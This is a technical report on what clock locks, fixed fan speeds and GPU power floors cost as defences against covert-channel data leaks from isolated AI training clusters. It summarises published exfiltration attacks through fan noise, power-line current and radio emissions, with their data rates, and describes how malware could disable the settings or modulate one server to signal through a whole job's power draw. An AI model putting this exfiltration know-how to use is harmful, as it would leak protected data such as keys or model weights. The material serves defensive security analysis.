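# The cost of fixing clocks, fan speeds and power floors against covert leaks from AI training clusters

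## The three settings, the leaks they target and how their cost is measured

Armed forces, banks and operators of critical infrastructure often keep their most sensitive computers off every outside network, an arrangement called an air gap. Malware can still get in. The worm Agent.btz reached US military networks in 2008 on an infected USB drive, according to *COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022), and other malware has come in through suppliers and insiders. To get data out without a network, the malware then needs a physical route.

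Every running computer gives off emanations: sound, heat, radio waves, and changes in the current it draws. Malware can vary one of these on purpose so that a nearby sensor can read a message from it. This is a covert channel, a way of sending data through a physical effect that was not meant to carry data. An isolated AI training cluster is exposed to this too. Its developer can shield the building, or have the machines' firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware) hold fan speed, clock frequency and power draw constant, which leaves malware little to vary. Holding them constant slows training and uses more electricity. On a cluster with thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training), a change of a few per cent in either training speed or electricity use costs a lot of money, possibly more than the shielding would.

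### How an isolated machine can leak

A cooling fan gets louder and higher in pitch as it speeds up, and software can change its speed. *Fansmitter* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016) used this to send data from a desktop PC without speakers to a mobile phone, at 15 bits a minute from one metre away and 10 bits a minute from eight. At the faster rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 17 minutes to send. A later survey, *Mind The Gap* (2024), lists fans on both graphics cards and ordinary processors as sources.

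Current draw is a much faster route. A processor draws more current when it works than when it idles, so software that controls the workload also controls, within limits, the current in the building's wiring. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) read data from a PC at 1,000 bits a second without errors, using a probe clamped around its power cable. From a server, they read 100 bits a second without errors. At the building's electrical panel, where other equipment adds noise, the PC's rate fell to 10 bits a second, with about 4% of the bits wrong. Changes in workload also change how much heat a machine gives off, and an earlier demonstration, BitWhisper, used that heat to pass messages between two adjacent computers through their built-in temperature sensors.

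A chip's radio emission depends partly on its clock, the regular electrical pulse that paces it. The wires that carry the pulse act as weak antennas, so the emission changes with the clock frequency. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers Turn AMD Radeon GPU Into a Radio Transmitter to Steal Data* describes how a researcher at the security firm Duo shifted the clock of an unmodified graphics card and received the data 50 feet away, through a wall. *DVFS as a Security Failure of TrustZone-enabled Heterogeneous SoC* (2019) demonstrated a similar leak from a smaller chip. DVFS, or dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, automatically adjusts a chip's clock and voltage to its load, and nearly every modern processor has it.

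These rates are fast enough to leak passwords and keys but too slow to leak whole models. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter, so one machine sending 1,000 bits a second would need about 200 years to transmit it.

All of these channels need a quantity that takes at least two distinguishable values. A listener learns nothing from a fan that turns at one speed whatever the software does, a clock that never changes frequency, or a machine that always draws the same power.

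Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Maya* that nobody can build a perfectly constant power signal, because a controller can correct a drift from the target only after detecting it. Each change in the workload therefore leaves a short burst in the power signal. Their defence, built on two multicore machines, instead varies the power in patterns unrelated to the real work.

Locking the clock stops leaks that work by changing the clock, but stopping leaks that come from changes in load also requires holding the machine's power steady. In *COVID-bit*, malware varies the load on the processor to make the computer's power regulation emit radio waves that carry up to 1,000 bits a second. Guri tested whether locking the clock would stop this leak. The signal was 35 decibels above the noise with the processor locked at 4.8 GHz, and 15 decibels above it at 1 GHz. That is a hundredfold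 drop in signal power, but the remaining signal was still about thirty times as strong as the noise, and the drop required running the processor at roughly a fifth of its speed.

### What each setting does and what enforces it

A clock lock holds a GPU's core frequency at one value instead of letting firmware vary it. An administrator sets it with nvidia-smi, the management program for NVIDIA's GPUs, and the GPU's driver and on-board firmware carry it out. NVIDIA documents several conditions under which the chip still runs below the requested clock. If the chip exceeds its power cap, an upper limit on its draw, the firmware lowers the clock. Thermal throttling, which automatically lowers the clock when a chip gets too hot, can cut the core frequency by half or more. An operator who wants a constant clock therefore has to choose a frequency that the chip can sustain without nearing its power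 or temperature limits, and gives up any extra speed it would have reached in better conditions. *Hot Pixels* (2023) demonstrated leaks through frequency, power and temperature on processors from several makers. It says such leaks may persist for years because disabling DVFS (dynamic voltage and frequency scaling) entails "severe practical drawbacks".

The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's main board, controls the fans in the server's enclosure. Many data-centre GPUs have no fans of their own and rely on these. The BMC normally adjusts fan speed according to temperature. In OpenBMC's *phosphor-pid-control*, an open-source program for such controllers, each cooling zone has at least one fan and one temperature sensor, and a control loop keeps adjusting the fans to hold the zone within its limits. An operator can override the loop. Supermicro's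 *Fan Speeds*, a page from a server manual, lists a standard mode that runs the fans at 60% of full drive by default, an "optimal" mode that starts them at 50%, and a full-speed mode at 100%. Full speed is the simplest fixed setting and the safest for the chips. A lower fixed speed saves electricity but risks thermal throttling, which would disturb the clock lock.

The power floor is a lower limit on a GPU's power draw, which the chip maintains by burning extra power when the workload needs less. NVIDIA introduced it as "power smoothing" with the GB200, a recent data-centre product. The operator sets the floor as a percentage of the maximum, so a 1,000-watt module with a 50% floor never draws less than 500 watts while the floor is active. The operator also sets how fast power may rise and fall, and how long the floor stays on after the work stops. The GPU's own power controller enforces these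 settings using hardware counters, and can react much faster than software. The circuit that burns the power wears out with use, and NVIDIA provides a reading of how much of its life remains.

Even at its highest setting, the floor leaves some room for a signal. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, report that the GB200 accepts a floor of at most 90% of TDP (thermal design power, the sustained power a chip's maker rates it for), while brief peaks may reach at least 110%. The chip's power can therefore still vary by a fifth of TDP. The floor also may not cover the CPU, the server's general-purpose processor, on which the attacks in *PowerHammer* and *COVID-bit* ran. GPUs account for only somewhat more than half of the power provisioned for a GB200 server. On some NVIDIA products, the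 "module" to which power readings apply includes the CPU. Where it does not, a GPU floor leaves the CPU's draw as variable as before.

Security also depends on who can switch the settings off. Locking or unlocking the clock with nvidia-smi requires root, the highest level of access on the server's operating system, and capable malware will try to obtain it. Guri and colleagues note that low-level malware can also bypass software that regulates fan speed. The BMC is separate from the operating system, but OpenBMC's fan program accepts manual commands over a standard management interface, so an operator would have to block the server's own software from using it. The power floor is somewhat better protected, because a cloud provider can program it "out-of-band", through a management channel that does not pass through the customer's operating system.

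### One step of training

The cost of the settings depends on what the GPUs are doing when the settings constrain them. Developers usually train large models with synchronous data parallelism, in which many GPUs run copies of one model on different data and combine their results before any of them continues. Each such round is called a step. The largest models also split each copy across several GPUs.

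Choukse and colleagues describe the sequence of a training step. Each GPU runs its share of the data through the model to produce predictions, then works backwards to compute gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. The GPUs then exchange their gradients over the network and average or sum them, an operation called all-reduce, so that every copy of the model has the same result. Each GPU updates its parameters and the next step begins. Because no GPU can start the next step until the slowest has delivered its gradients, a setting that slows one machine slows the whole job.

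During the computation a GPU draws close to its TDP. During the exchange its arithmetic units do little work, and its power can fall close to the idle level. Power also falls when the cluster saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state kept in case of failure. The dips occur from about once a second to once every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Because all the GPUs dip together, the draw of a single data centre can swing by tens of megawatts. Engineers can shorten the dips by overlapping some of the exchange with computation, but most jobs still have a substantial pause at the end of each step.

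The depth of the dips is less certain. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a training cluster with parameters from earlier research on grid stability. In the simulation, the high-power phase takes up 55 to 80% of each step. During the rest of the step, the power above the facility's fixed overhead falls by about 30% of its peak. The fall is about 80% for fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data. A power floor has to fill these dips, so deeper dips add more to the electricity bill.

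A clock lock therefore slows the job mostly in the computing phase, when arithmetic speed limits progress. A power floor uses extra electricity mostly in the communication phase, when the GPU would otherwise draw little power. Fixed-speed fans run the same way in both phases.

### Three measures of cost

Throughput is the amount of training work the whole job completes per unit of time. The throughput loss, *L*, is the percentage by which a setting reduces it. If a setting lengthens a step from 1.00 to 1.05 seconds, the cluster completes 1/1.05 as much work in the same time, so *L* is 4.8%.

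Extra energy, *e*, is the percentage change in the cluster's electricity use over a given period, relative to a baseline of the same cluster running the same job without the setting. It can be negative. A GPU locked at a low frequency draws less power, so a clock lock may reduce throughput while saving electricity. Choukse and colleagues, who write about power swings rather than security, also treat performance loss and wasted energy as separate quantities that a solution should keep small.

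Money per year puts the two on one scale. Suppose the hardware and building cost *H* a year, with the purchase price spread over their working life (about five years for a GPU), and the baseline electricity bill is *P*. The operator used to pay *H* + *P* for a year's work. With a setting on, it pays *eP* more for electricity and gets a fraction *L* less work, which would cost *L*(*H* + *P*) to replace at the old rate. The yearly cost of the setting is then

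*C* = *L*(*H* + *P*) + *eP*.

A given percentage loss of throughput costs more than the same percentage rise in energy use, because it wastes spending on hardware and buildings as well as electricity. In a hypothetical cluster that costs $100 million a year for hardware and building and $10 million for electricity, a 5% throughput loss costs $5.5 million a year, while 5% extra energy costs $0.5 million. The formula leaves out some costs that are harder to price, such as wear on the power-smoothing circuit and the commercial cost of finishing a model late.

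### What others have measured

No published work appears to have evaluated a clock lock, fixed fans or a power floor as a security measure on a training cluster. Any estimate of their cost therefore has to rely on related measurements, most of which researchers made to save energy or protect the electricity grid.

The security experiments used small machines. Guri tested clock locking on a PC, and *Maya* ran on two multicore computers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) comes closer to the hardware in a training cluster, with power measurements from an NVIDIA H200 NVL, but this is one data-centre GPU rather than a cluster, and the paper studies what an observer can learn from the power signal.

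Kimpson and colleagues estimate how much extra computation it takes to hide a power signal at the scale of a data centre. They consider the verification of AI treaties, where an inspector reads a power meter and the cluster's operator tries to conceal that it is training a model. They tested eight ways to hide the training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated their detector. This did not reduce throughput, but in small-scale training runs the operator needed 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same model quality. That figure does not apply to the three settings here, because they don't change how the model learns. The detection results also rely on simulated power traces.

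The grid studies use real clusters and firmware, but they aim at a looser target than a defence against leaks would. Utilities worry about large, slow swings in power. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 cycles a second as a typical critical range, and their example is a 100-megawatt job that the utility allows to fluctuate by 10 megawatts. The strongest signal in *PowerHammer* was about 20 milliamperes, or a few watts at mains voltage, and it varied thousands of times a second. A receiver outside a data centre would have to find such a signal in far more noise than a laboratory has. Still, a power floor that satisfies a utility may leave plenty of signal for an eavesdropper, and its cost is more likely to understate than overstate the cost of a floor strict enough for security.

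## How one slow GPU delays the whole job

Since each training step waits for the slowest GPU, its length is a maximum. If *N* workers need the times *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T_N* for their shares of a step, the step takes

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T_N*).

*DropCompute* (Giladi, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2023) models the time for a training step as the slowest worker's computing time plus a fixed time for exchanging gradients. The workers' average speed does not appear in the formula, because a worker that finishes early only waits. How much a security setting slows training therefore depends on its effect on the slowest worker.

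### Even and uneven slowdowns

If a setting makes every worker 5% slower, every term in the maximum grows by 5%, and so does the step time. The slowdown is the same whether the cluster has 8 GPUs or 80,000.

If the slowdown comes from a lower clock, the job loses somewhat less than that, because communication moves at the pace of the network, as *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026), a theoretical paper on jobs that share a power supply, points out. If computing takes up a fraction *a* of the step, and the clock falls from *f*₀ to *f*, the new step time relative to the old one is

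*T*′/*T* = *a* × *f*₀/*f* + (1 − *a*).

With *a* at 80%, a clock 5% lower makes the step 4.2% longer, which is a throughput loss *L* of 4.0%.

When the slowdown is uneven, *f* in this formula becomes the clock of the slowest GPU. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Amazon's training clusters, gives the clocks of four GPUs at different temperatures. The two at 50°C and 60°C ran at 1.93 GHz, one at 69°C ran at 1.78 GHz, and one at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz. If one GPU in a cluster of 10,000 running at 1.93 GHz overheated and slowed to 1.38 GHz, perhaps because its fan speed was set too low, the cluster's average clock would fall by 0.003%. Each step would take up to 32% longer, and the job would lose up to 24% of its throughput.

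Software pauses also cause less delay when all workers pause together. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Python programs occasionally stop for hundreds of milliseconds to free unused memory. Each process did this at its own time, and each pause held up the whole job. When ByteDance's engineers made all the workers pause together, once every 500 steps, a job with 128 data-parallel workers ran 12.6% faster. As a simplified example, if 128 workers each pause at one random step in every 500, about 23% of steps contain a pause, compared with 0.2% if they all pause at the same step.

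### The odds in a large cluster

If each node has a probability *p* of being slow, independently of the others, then all *N* are fast with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one is slow is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If one node in 10,000 is slow (*p* = 0.0001), a job on 10,000 nodes has a 63% chance of including at least one slow node. If nodes slow down briefly and at random, they delay 63% of the job's steps. If some nodes are always slow, 63% of jobs this size are delayed at every step until somebody finds and replaces the slow node.

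Most variation is less dramatic than a node that is either fast or slow. Giladi and colleagues also treat the case where each worker's time follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected time of the slowest is then approximately

*μ* + *σ* × [(1 − *γ*) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(e*N*))],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations and *γ* is a constant, about 0.577. For 10,000 workers the bracket comes to about 3.9. If step times vary by 1%, the slowest worker therefore takes about 3.9% longer than the average one. The penalty grows very slowly with size, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of *N*.

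The bell curve is a mild assumption because it makes very long delays extremely rare. *Accelerating Parallel Stochastic Gradient Descent via Non-blocking Mini-batches* (2022) uses an exponential distribution, which makes long delays more common. The expected maximum is then the average multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. The table applies the three formulas to clusters of different sizes.

| Workers | Chance of at least one slow worker (*p* = 0.0001) | Slowest worker above the mean (normal, *σ* = 1%) | Longest delay (exponential, average delay 1% of a step) |
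|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 4.4% | 12.1% |

A wider spread in worker times raises the maximum even when the average stays the same, as *High Throughput Synchronous Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) notes. A security setting that narrows the spread can therefore offset its own slowdown. For example, a clock lock that made the average worker 3.9% slower but completely removed a 1% spread across 10,000 workers would not reduce throughput.

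*N* is also smaller than the number of GPUs, because Giladi and colleagues count data-parallel workers, meaning complete copies of the model. If 128 GPUs share each copy, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs has only 125 workers. But the GPUs inside a copy synchronise with each other much more often than once a step, so random variation delays them more. If a GPU's time for each of 100 layers varies by 1%, independently from layer to layer, the fast and slow layers largely cancel and its total for the step varies by only 0.1%. But if eight such GPUs wait for each other after every layer, each layer takes as long as the slowest of the eight, on average 1.4% above the mean, and these delays add up to make the whole step 1.4% longer on average.

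### When independence and the bell curve fail

Jain, Tran and colleagues (2024) report in *PAL* that slow GPUs in large clusters stay slow from day to day, so a GPU's speed is not random at each step. The differences between GPUs also depend on the work. Speeds varied by 22% on a compute-heavy image-recognition model, but by only 1% on a program limited by memory. In one cluster of 128 GPUs, a few took more than 2.5 times as long as the median, which is too slow for a bell curve with a 1% spread to explain.

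A GPU's position in the server also affects its speed. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured servers in which air flows from front to back, so the front GPUs warm the air that reaches the rear ones. The rear GPUs ran up to 27% hotter and lowered their clocks more throughout the run. If every server has slow GPUs in the same places, even a small cluster contains them, and adding more servers of the same kind hardly raises the maximum delay. Replacing the slow GPUs would not help, because the new ones would sit in the same warm air.

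A shared power limit or cooling system can slow a whole group of GPUs at once, and network congestion delays many transfers. When delays coincide, the maximum is lower than the formula for independent delays suggests, and in the extreme case all the GPUs slow down equally. Rare but very long delays raise the maximum above the formula's estimate.

In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran identical matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's production clusters. The times differed between GPUs by 1.6 to 14%, depending on the hardware and the calculation. When they repeated the same calculation 1,000 times on one GPU, its time varied by 1 to 6.5%. Thermal limits accounted for 76% of the clock changes they recorded in one such test.

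They also timed the steps of a job on more than 64,000 GPUs. The median step took 19.3 seconds, and one step in twenty took 21.6 seconds or more, 12% above the median. Independent, normally distributed delays would be unlikely to produce that gap, because among tens of thousands of GPUs the slowest would be late by a large but nearly constant amount at every step. The gap suggests shared causes, occasional long delays or differences in the work from step to step. The table's figures therefore illustrate how the penalty grows, but an operator who wants to know how much a setting slows a job has to measure the slowest GPUs in the actual cluster.

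### How a delay travels through the job

Training the largest models combines several ways of dividing the work among GPUs, and a delay can spread through each of them. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs, usually in one server, share the arithmetic of every layer and combine their results after each one. In pipeline parallelism, groups of GPUs called stages hold different layers, and the data moves through the stages in small portions called microbatches. In data parallelism, many such pipelines run side by side.

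Lin and colleagues trace how one slow GPU delays an entire cluster within a single step. Within a layer, the slow GPU holds up the others in its server, which form its tensor-parallel group and share its layers. The group is one stage of a pipeline, so the next stage sits idle until its microbatch arrives. The whole pipeline then finishes late, and at the end of the step every other pipeline waits for the late pipeline's gradients.

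A pipeline stage with less work than the others has some idle time, which can absorb part of the delay from a slow GPU. Golden and colleagues tested this by holding one GPU at 1,200 MHz while the rest ran normally. They based that figure on a survey of 286,212 H100 GPUs at full load, whose average clocks ranged from about 945 to 1,980 MHz. The 95th-percentile step time (the time that one step in twenty exceeds) rose by 6.9% to 18.3%, depending on which stage contained the slow GPU. The simple formula would give a larger increase of about 33% if the other GPUs ran at 1,700 MHz and computing took 80% of the step. An operator who knows which GPUs are slow can therefore recover part of the loss by placing them in stages with less work.

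Idle time also depends on how rigidly the software orders the work. *A Readiness-Driven Runtime for Pipeline-Parallel Training under Runtime Variability* (2026) describes 300 repetitions of one training procedure whose timing varied from run to run, even with the same model, data and hardware. With a fixed order, a stage may wait for a late microbatch while another microbatch is ready. Letting the stage process whichever is ready reduces its idle time.

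Parts other than GPUs can also slow a job, sometimes without raising an alarm. Liu and colleagues describe a network adapter that failed during training. The communication software automatically rerouted its GPU's traffic through another GPU's adapter, which kept the job running but doubled the load on the second adapter. Each step of the whole job then took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4, a slowdown of 3.6%. Go and colleagues saw a much worse case, in which a power failure in one node made its GPUs more than four times slower and disrupted the entire pipeline.

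### Stragglers in production

Lin and colleagues at ByteDance and New York University measured how much time real jobs lose this way. They analysed 3,079 jobs that ran on a ByteDance cluster between January and May 2024, each using at least 128 GPUs. In about a tenth of the training steps, a profiler recorded when each major operation started and ended.

Their method, what-if analysis, simulates the same job without stragglers. All operations of one type would then take equally long, so the simulator gives every computing operation the average duration for its type, and every data transfer the median. It then replays the job, starting each operation as soon as the operations it depends on have finished. The slowdown *S* is the original job time divided by this ideal time, and the share of GPU-hours wasted is 1 − 1/*S*. To check the method, they slowed one GPU in a test job by three amounts.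 The job took 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03 times as long, and the simulator estimated 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower than the ideal and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. The worst tenth of jobs lost at least 21% of their GPU-hours.

The maximum rule implies that larger jobs should slow down more, but Lin and colleagues found no clear positive correlation between a job's size and its slowdown. They suggest this is because engineers watch and tune the largest jobs more carefully, and because jobs with long texts, which straggle more for other reasons, tend to be smaller. The rule still holds within each job, but these differences between jobs outweigh the effect of size. The data are also limited for the very largest clusters, since only 3.6% of the jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more.

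Faulty machines were also a minor cause. The slowest 3% of workers explained more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7% of straggling jobs. Uneven work was much more common. In 39.3% of jobs, most of the slowdown came from the last pipeline stage, which does an extra calculation. Texts of different lengths, which take different amounts of computing, affected 21.4% of jobs. Clocks, fans and power don't cause either problem. In jobs like these, a slightly slow GPU may add no delay if it would otherwise have spent the time waiting for an overloaded stage.

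The few jobs with faulty machines were slowed much more, however, taking 3.04 times as long as the ideal on average, against 1.28 for straggling jobs in general. The study probably understates how much slow GPUs contribute to delays. Its profiler recorded whole microbatches, so it could not isolate a GPU that constantly held back its tensor-parallel group, as a permanently throttled GPU would. The analysis covered 38% of the jobs and 56% of the GPU-hours, because the other traces were unusable. The ideal time is also calculated from averages, so a slowdown that affected every GPU equally would not show up in the results. If ByteDance had locked every clock 10% lower, *S* would have stayed about the same.

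Other clusters have had more trouble with hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, reports that operators repeatedly removed certain nodes because they had slowed down. It also cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which 59% of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow components and were delayed by 35% on average. Lin and colleagues point out that this study included only 27 jobs of that size, on a cluster where different users' jobs competed for resources.

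At Amazon, Liu and colleagues built a system that compares each node with its peers during training and takes suspicious ones out for testing. On a job with thousands of GPUs, the average step time fell from 17 seconds to 10, and the variation between runs fell from 20% to 1%. This gain is far larger than the ByteDance results would suggest, but ByteDance had already screened its machines, so its figures cover only the problems that remained. The two studies are consistent if bad nodes are common before screening, and rare but very disruptive after it. Screening is more important in a cluster with security settings, because a node that can't sustain the chosen clock will slow all the others. Liu and colleagues also found that a fixed CPU frequency can give higher and steadier training throughput than one that varies with the load.

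### Hot and cool GPUs in one server

Even healthy GPUs in one server differ enough to slow a job by a few per cent. In *Lit Silicon*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) studied two servers, each with eight AMD MI300X GPUs, as the servers trained small language models. The eight GPUs in each server had identical work. In one server, the highest GPU temperature was about 16% above the lowest, and the highest clock about 6% above the lowest. The hotter GPUs generally ran slower, though the slowest was only the second hottest.

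The delay builds up within each step. All the GPUs start together, and the cooler ones gradually pull ahead. When a cool GPU needs data from the others, it starts the communication and has to wait for the slowest. It carries on with other calculations in the meantime, but the waiting communication takes up some of the chip's resources and slows those calculations. After a number of layers, the cool GPUs lose as much time this way as they gain from their higher clocks, and their lead stops growing. They wait again at the end of the step, so their extra speed uses power without shortening the step.

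Kurzynski and colleagues corrected this by giving each GPU its own power cap. They tried three versions:

- Lowering the caps of the fast GPUs saved 4% of power with almost no change in throughput.
- Moving power from the fast GPUs to the slow ones, with the total unchanged, raised throughput by 3%.
- Giving the GPUs some of the power that the server's CPUs were not using raised throughput by 4%, and by up to 6% when the GPUs started from a cap of 550 watts.

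Their mathematical model predicted about twice the throughput gain they measured. They tested only single servers, so the gain across a large cluster remains unknown. But on the two servers they examined, the best caps changed little across different models and settings, and a second tuning within three months gave a similar saving.

According to their analysis, running all the GPUs at the same frequency removes the problem. A clock lock is meant to do this, although some spread can remain. Equal power caps do not achieve it, because a hot or less efficient chip needs more power to reach the same clock. Stopping a leak requires each GPU's power to stay constant over time, but different GPUs can draw different amounts. An operator who sets power for security reasons can therefore give each GPU its own fixed power level to keep their speeds equal, as throughput requires.

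*PACER* (2026) reports that limiting the clock frequency improved performance by 3 to 7% over the default power management by reducing the power spikes that trigger throttling.

### Why Meta spreads power cuts evenly

Meta applies the maximum rule when it manages power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt data centre with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. When the equipment that supplies the racks nears its limit, the operator has to reduce the power they use. If a job runs on *N* GPUs and has to give up *P* watts, Meta prefers to cut every GPU by *P*/*N* watts rather than cut a smaller number *Q* by *P*/*Q* watts each.

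In projections for the GB200, lowering a GPU's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduces its performance by 5%, and lowering it to 900 watts reduces it by 12%. Suppose a job on 1,000 of these GPUs has to give up 20 kilowatts. Cutting each GPU by 20 watts slows the job by at most about 0.5%. Cutting 100 GPUs by 200 watts each saves the same power directly, but the other 900 then wait for them, and the whole job slows by about 5%. Cutting 67 GPUs by roughly 300 watts each raises the loss to 12%. The difference shrinks if the job is mostly waiting for memory or the network, since power then has little effect on speed.

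Meta's control program, Dimmer, follows this rule as far as the wiring allows. When a piece of supply equipment reaches 97% of its limit, Dimmer gradually lowers the power of the GPUs in all the racks that equipment feeds. But a large job may extend far beyond those racks, and then even an equal cut within them leaves that part of the job slower than the rest. Dimmer therefore considers job size and avoids slowing the largest jobs where it can.

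Ardestani and colleagues also demonstrated the effect by changing the power limit of a single host (one server in a training job) and recording the power drawn by the rest of the job. When they slowed that host, the other hosts drew less power too, because they spent more of each step waiting for it.

They ran this test to improve power management, but the result also matters for security. Malware that controls one server could delay it at chosen steps, which would change the power draw of the entire job and produce a far larger signal than one server could alone. Locking the clocks would not prevent this, because software can delay a server in other ways, such as by overloading its CPU. A power floor on every GPU would weaken the signal by keeping power draw up while GPUs wait. Even at perhaps one bit per ten-second step, the malware could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 43 minutes.

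## What fixed clock frequencies cost

The performance lost by locking GPU clocks depends mainly on how far below their usual speeds the GPUs have to run. Those speeds vary, because the firmware constantly adjusts the clock and GPUs of the same model settle at different speeds.

### How firmware sets the clock

An unlocked GPU runs as fast as its power and temperature limits allow. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026), a study of energy use in language models, notes that NVIDIA does not publish the exact rules. Their effects are easy to measure, however. For *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), Ma, Afzal and colleagues ran trained language models on an H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded its clock during each kernel, a small GPU program that does a task such as a single matrix multiplication. Under a 600-watt limit, the heavy matrix multiplications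 needed to read a prompt ran at 1.5 to 1.6 GHz, while light kernels ran close to 1.98 GHz. Anyone who can measure an unlocked clock therefore learns something about the work, even if no malware is involved.

Each GPU manages its own limits. Small manufacturing differences make some chips draw more power than others at the same frequency, so they reach the power limit at a lower clock. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) ran one matrix multiplication on nearly all of the 416 V100 GPUs (an older NVIDIA model) in Longhorn, an air-cooled cluster in Texas. The settings allowed 1,530 MHz, but the GPUs ran at 1,300 to 1,440 MHz. Their running times differed by 9% and followed the clock almost exactly. Other clusters in the study used water or mineral oil for cooling, which evened out the temperatures but not the speeds. On Meta's A100s, a later model, Golden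 and colleagues found that clocks differed by about 500 MHz and power by 140 watts on the same calculation.

A clock locked across the whole cluster has to be one that the worst chip can sustain in the hottest position on the hottest day. In the measurements from Amazon, the GPU at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz, and locking the cluster at that clock would slow the GPUs running at 1.93 GHz by more than a quarter. The slowest H100 in Meta's survey averaged only about 945 MHz at full load, and no operator would lock a cluster at that speed. Operators would lose less performance by removing the slowest GPUs, or repairing their cooling, and then locking the rest at a clock that the worst remaining one can sustain. Power delivery also needs checking, since Liu and colleagues name instability in it as another cause of low clocks.

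### How the clock affects step time

The previous section's formula for a lower clock treated all computing time as limited by the core clock. Some calculations, however, spend most of their time waiting for data from the GPU's memory, which has a clock of its own. If *c* is the share of step time that the core clock really limits, the formula for a clock that falls from *f*₀ to *f* becomes

*T*(*f*)/*T*(*f*₀) = *c* × *f*₀/*f* + (1 − *c*).

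If *c* is 0.7, lowering the clock by 10% makes the step 0.7/0.9 + 0.3 = 1.078 times as long, so the throughput loss *L* is 7.2%.

Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) provide a test of the formula in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a server with four A100s, whose highest clock setting is 1,410 MHz. Training took 5% longer at a fixed 1,290 MHz than at the highest setting, and 18% longer at 1,170 MHz. The formula should give the same *c* for both reductions, but it gives 0.54 at 1,290 MHz and 0.88 at 1,170 MHz.

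A likely reason is that the GPUs never reached 1,410 MHz under full load, just as the V100s in Texas fell short of their setting. If they ran at about 1,370 MHz and *c* was close to 1, the formula predicts slowdowns of 6% and 17%, close to both measurements. A *c* near 1 is plausible for a single server, because the GPUs there lose little time to communication. In the six language models that Braga and colleagues timed, synchronisation and weight updates took only about 3 to 11% of the step. In a large cluster, *c* would be lower. *f*₀ should therefore be the clock that the slowest GPU sustains, not the one on the data sheet, and lowering the clock from the data-sheet value to the sustained one does not slow training.

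The formula also gives the slowdown from setting a lock too high. Suppose a GPU locked at 1.6 GHz overheats and drops to 1.2 GHz. With *c* at 0.7, each step takes 23% longer while this lasts. If each of 10,000 GPUs throttled independently 0.01% of the time, at least one would be throttling 63% of the time, and the average step would be about 15% longer. Lowering every clock by 5% to prevent this would lengthen the step by only 3.7%. Throttling would also defeat the purpose of the lock, because the clock would again change with the load.

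### Why a power cap is not a clock lock

Many operators already cap GPU power, and a lower cap also lowers the clock frequency. But the firmware still varies the frequency beneath the cap.

A power cap has no effect on a GPU that draws less than the cap. Ma and colleagues tested caps from 280 to 700 watts on an H200 generating text for one user at a time. This work mostly waits for memory, and the GPU drew only 150 to 215 watts. The clock stayed at about 1,830 MHz in 13 of 15 tests, regardless of the cap. It ran at 1,590 MHz in the other two, which they attributed to the firmware varying from run to run.

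Training draws far more power, so a power cap does take effect, but the clock then varies with the work. *Characterizing the Impact of GPU Power Management on an Exascale System* compares clock limits with power caps on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with AMD GPUs. On 32 nodes running a cosmology simulation, a clock limit of 980 MHz kept all the GPUs at that frequency with very little variation, and their power stayed near 300 watts. Under a power cap of 360 watts, the clocks rose and fell with the work, and some GPUs reached 1,700 MHz. In a training job, the clock would fall during computation and rise during each exchange of gradients, so its changes would match the timing of the training steps. Malware that changed the load could change the clock in the same way.

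This freedom is also why a power cap can slow work less than a clock limit. At the settings that gave the best performance per watt on one node, the power cap slowed the cosmology simulation by 10% and the clock limit by 19.6%. The capped GPUs sped up whenever the work needed less power, which a clock lock would prevent.

Low power caps can also make GPUs differ more in speed. When Sinha and colleagues varied the power limit on 12 V100s, running times differed by 9% at 300 watts and by 18% at 150 watts. GPU makers told them that the firmware may be less well tuned for such low limits.

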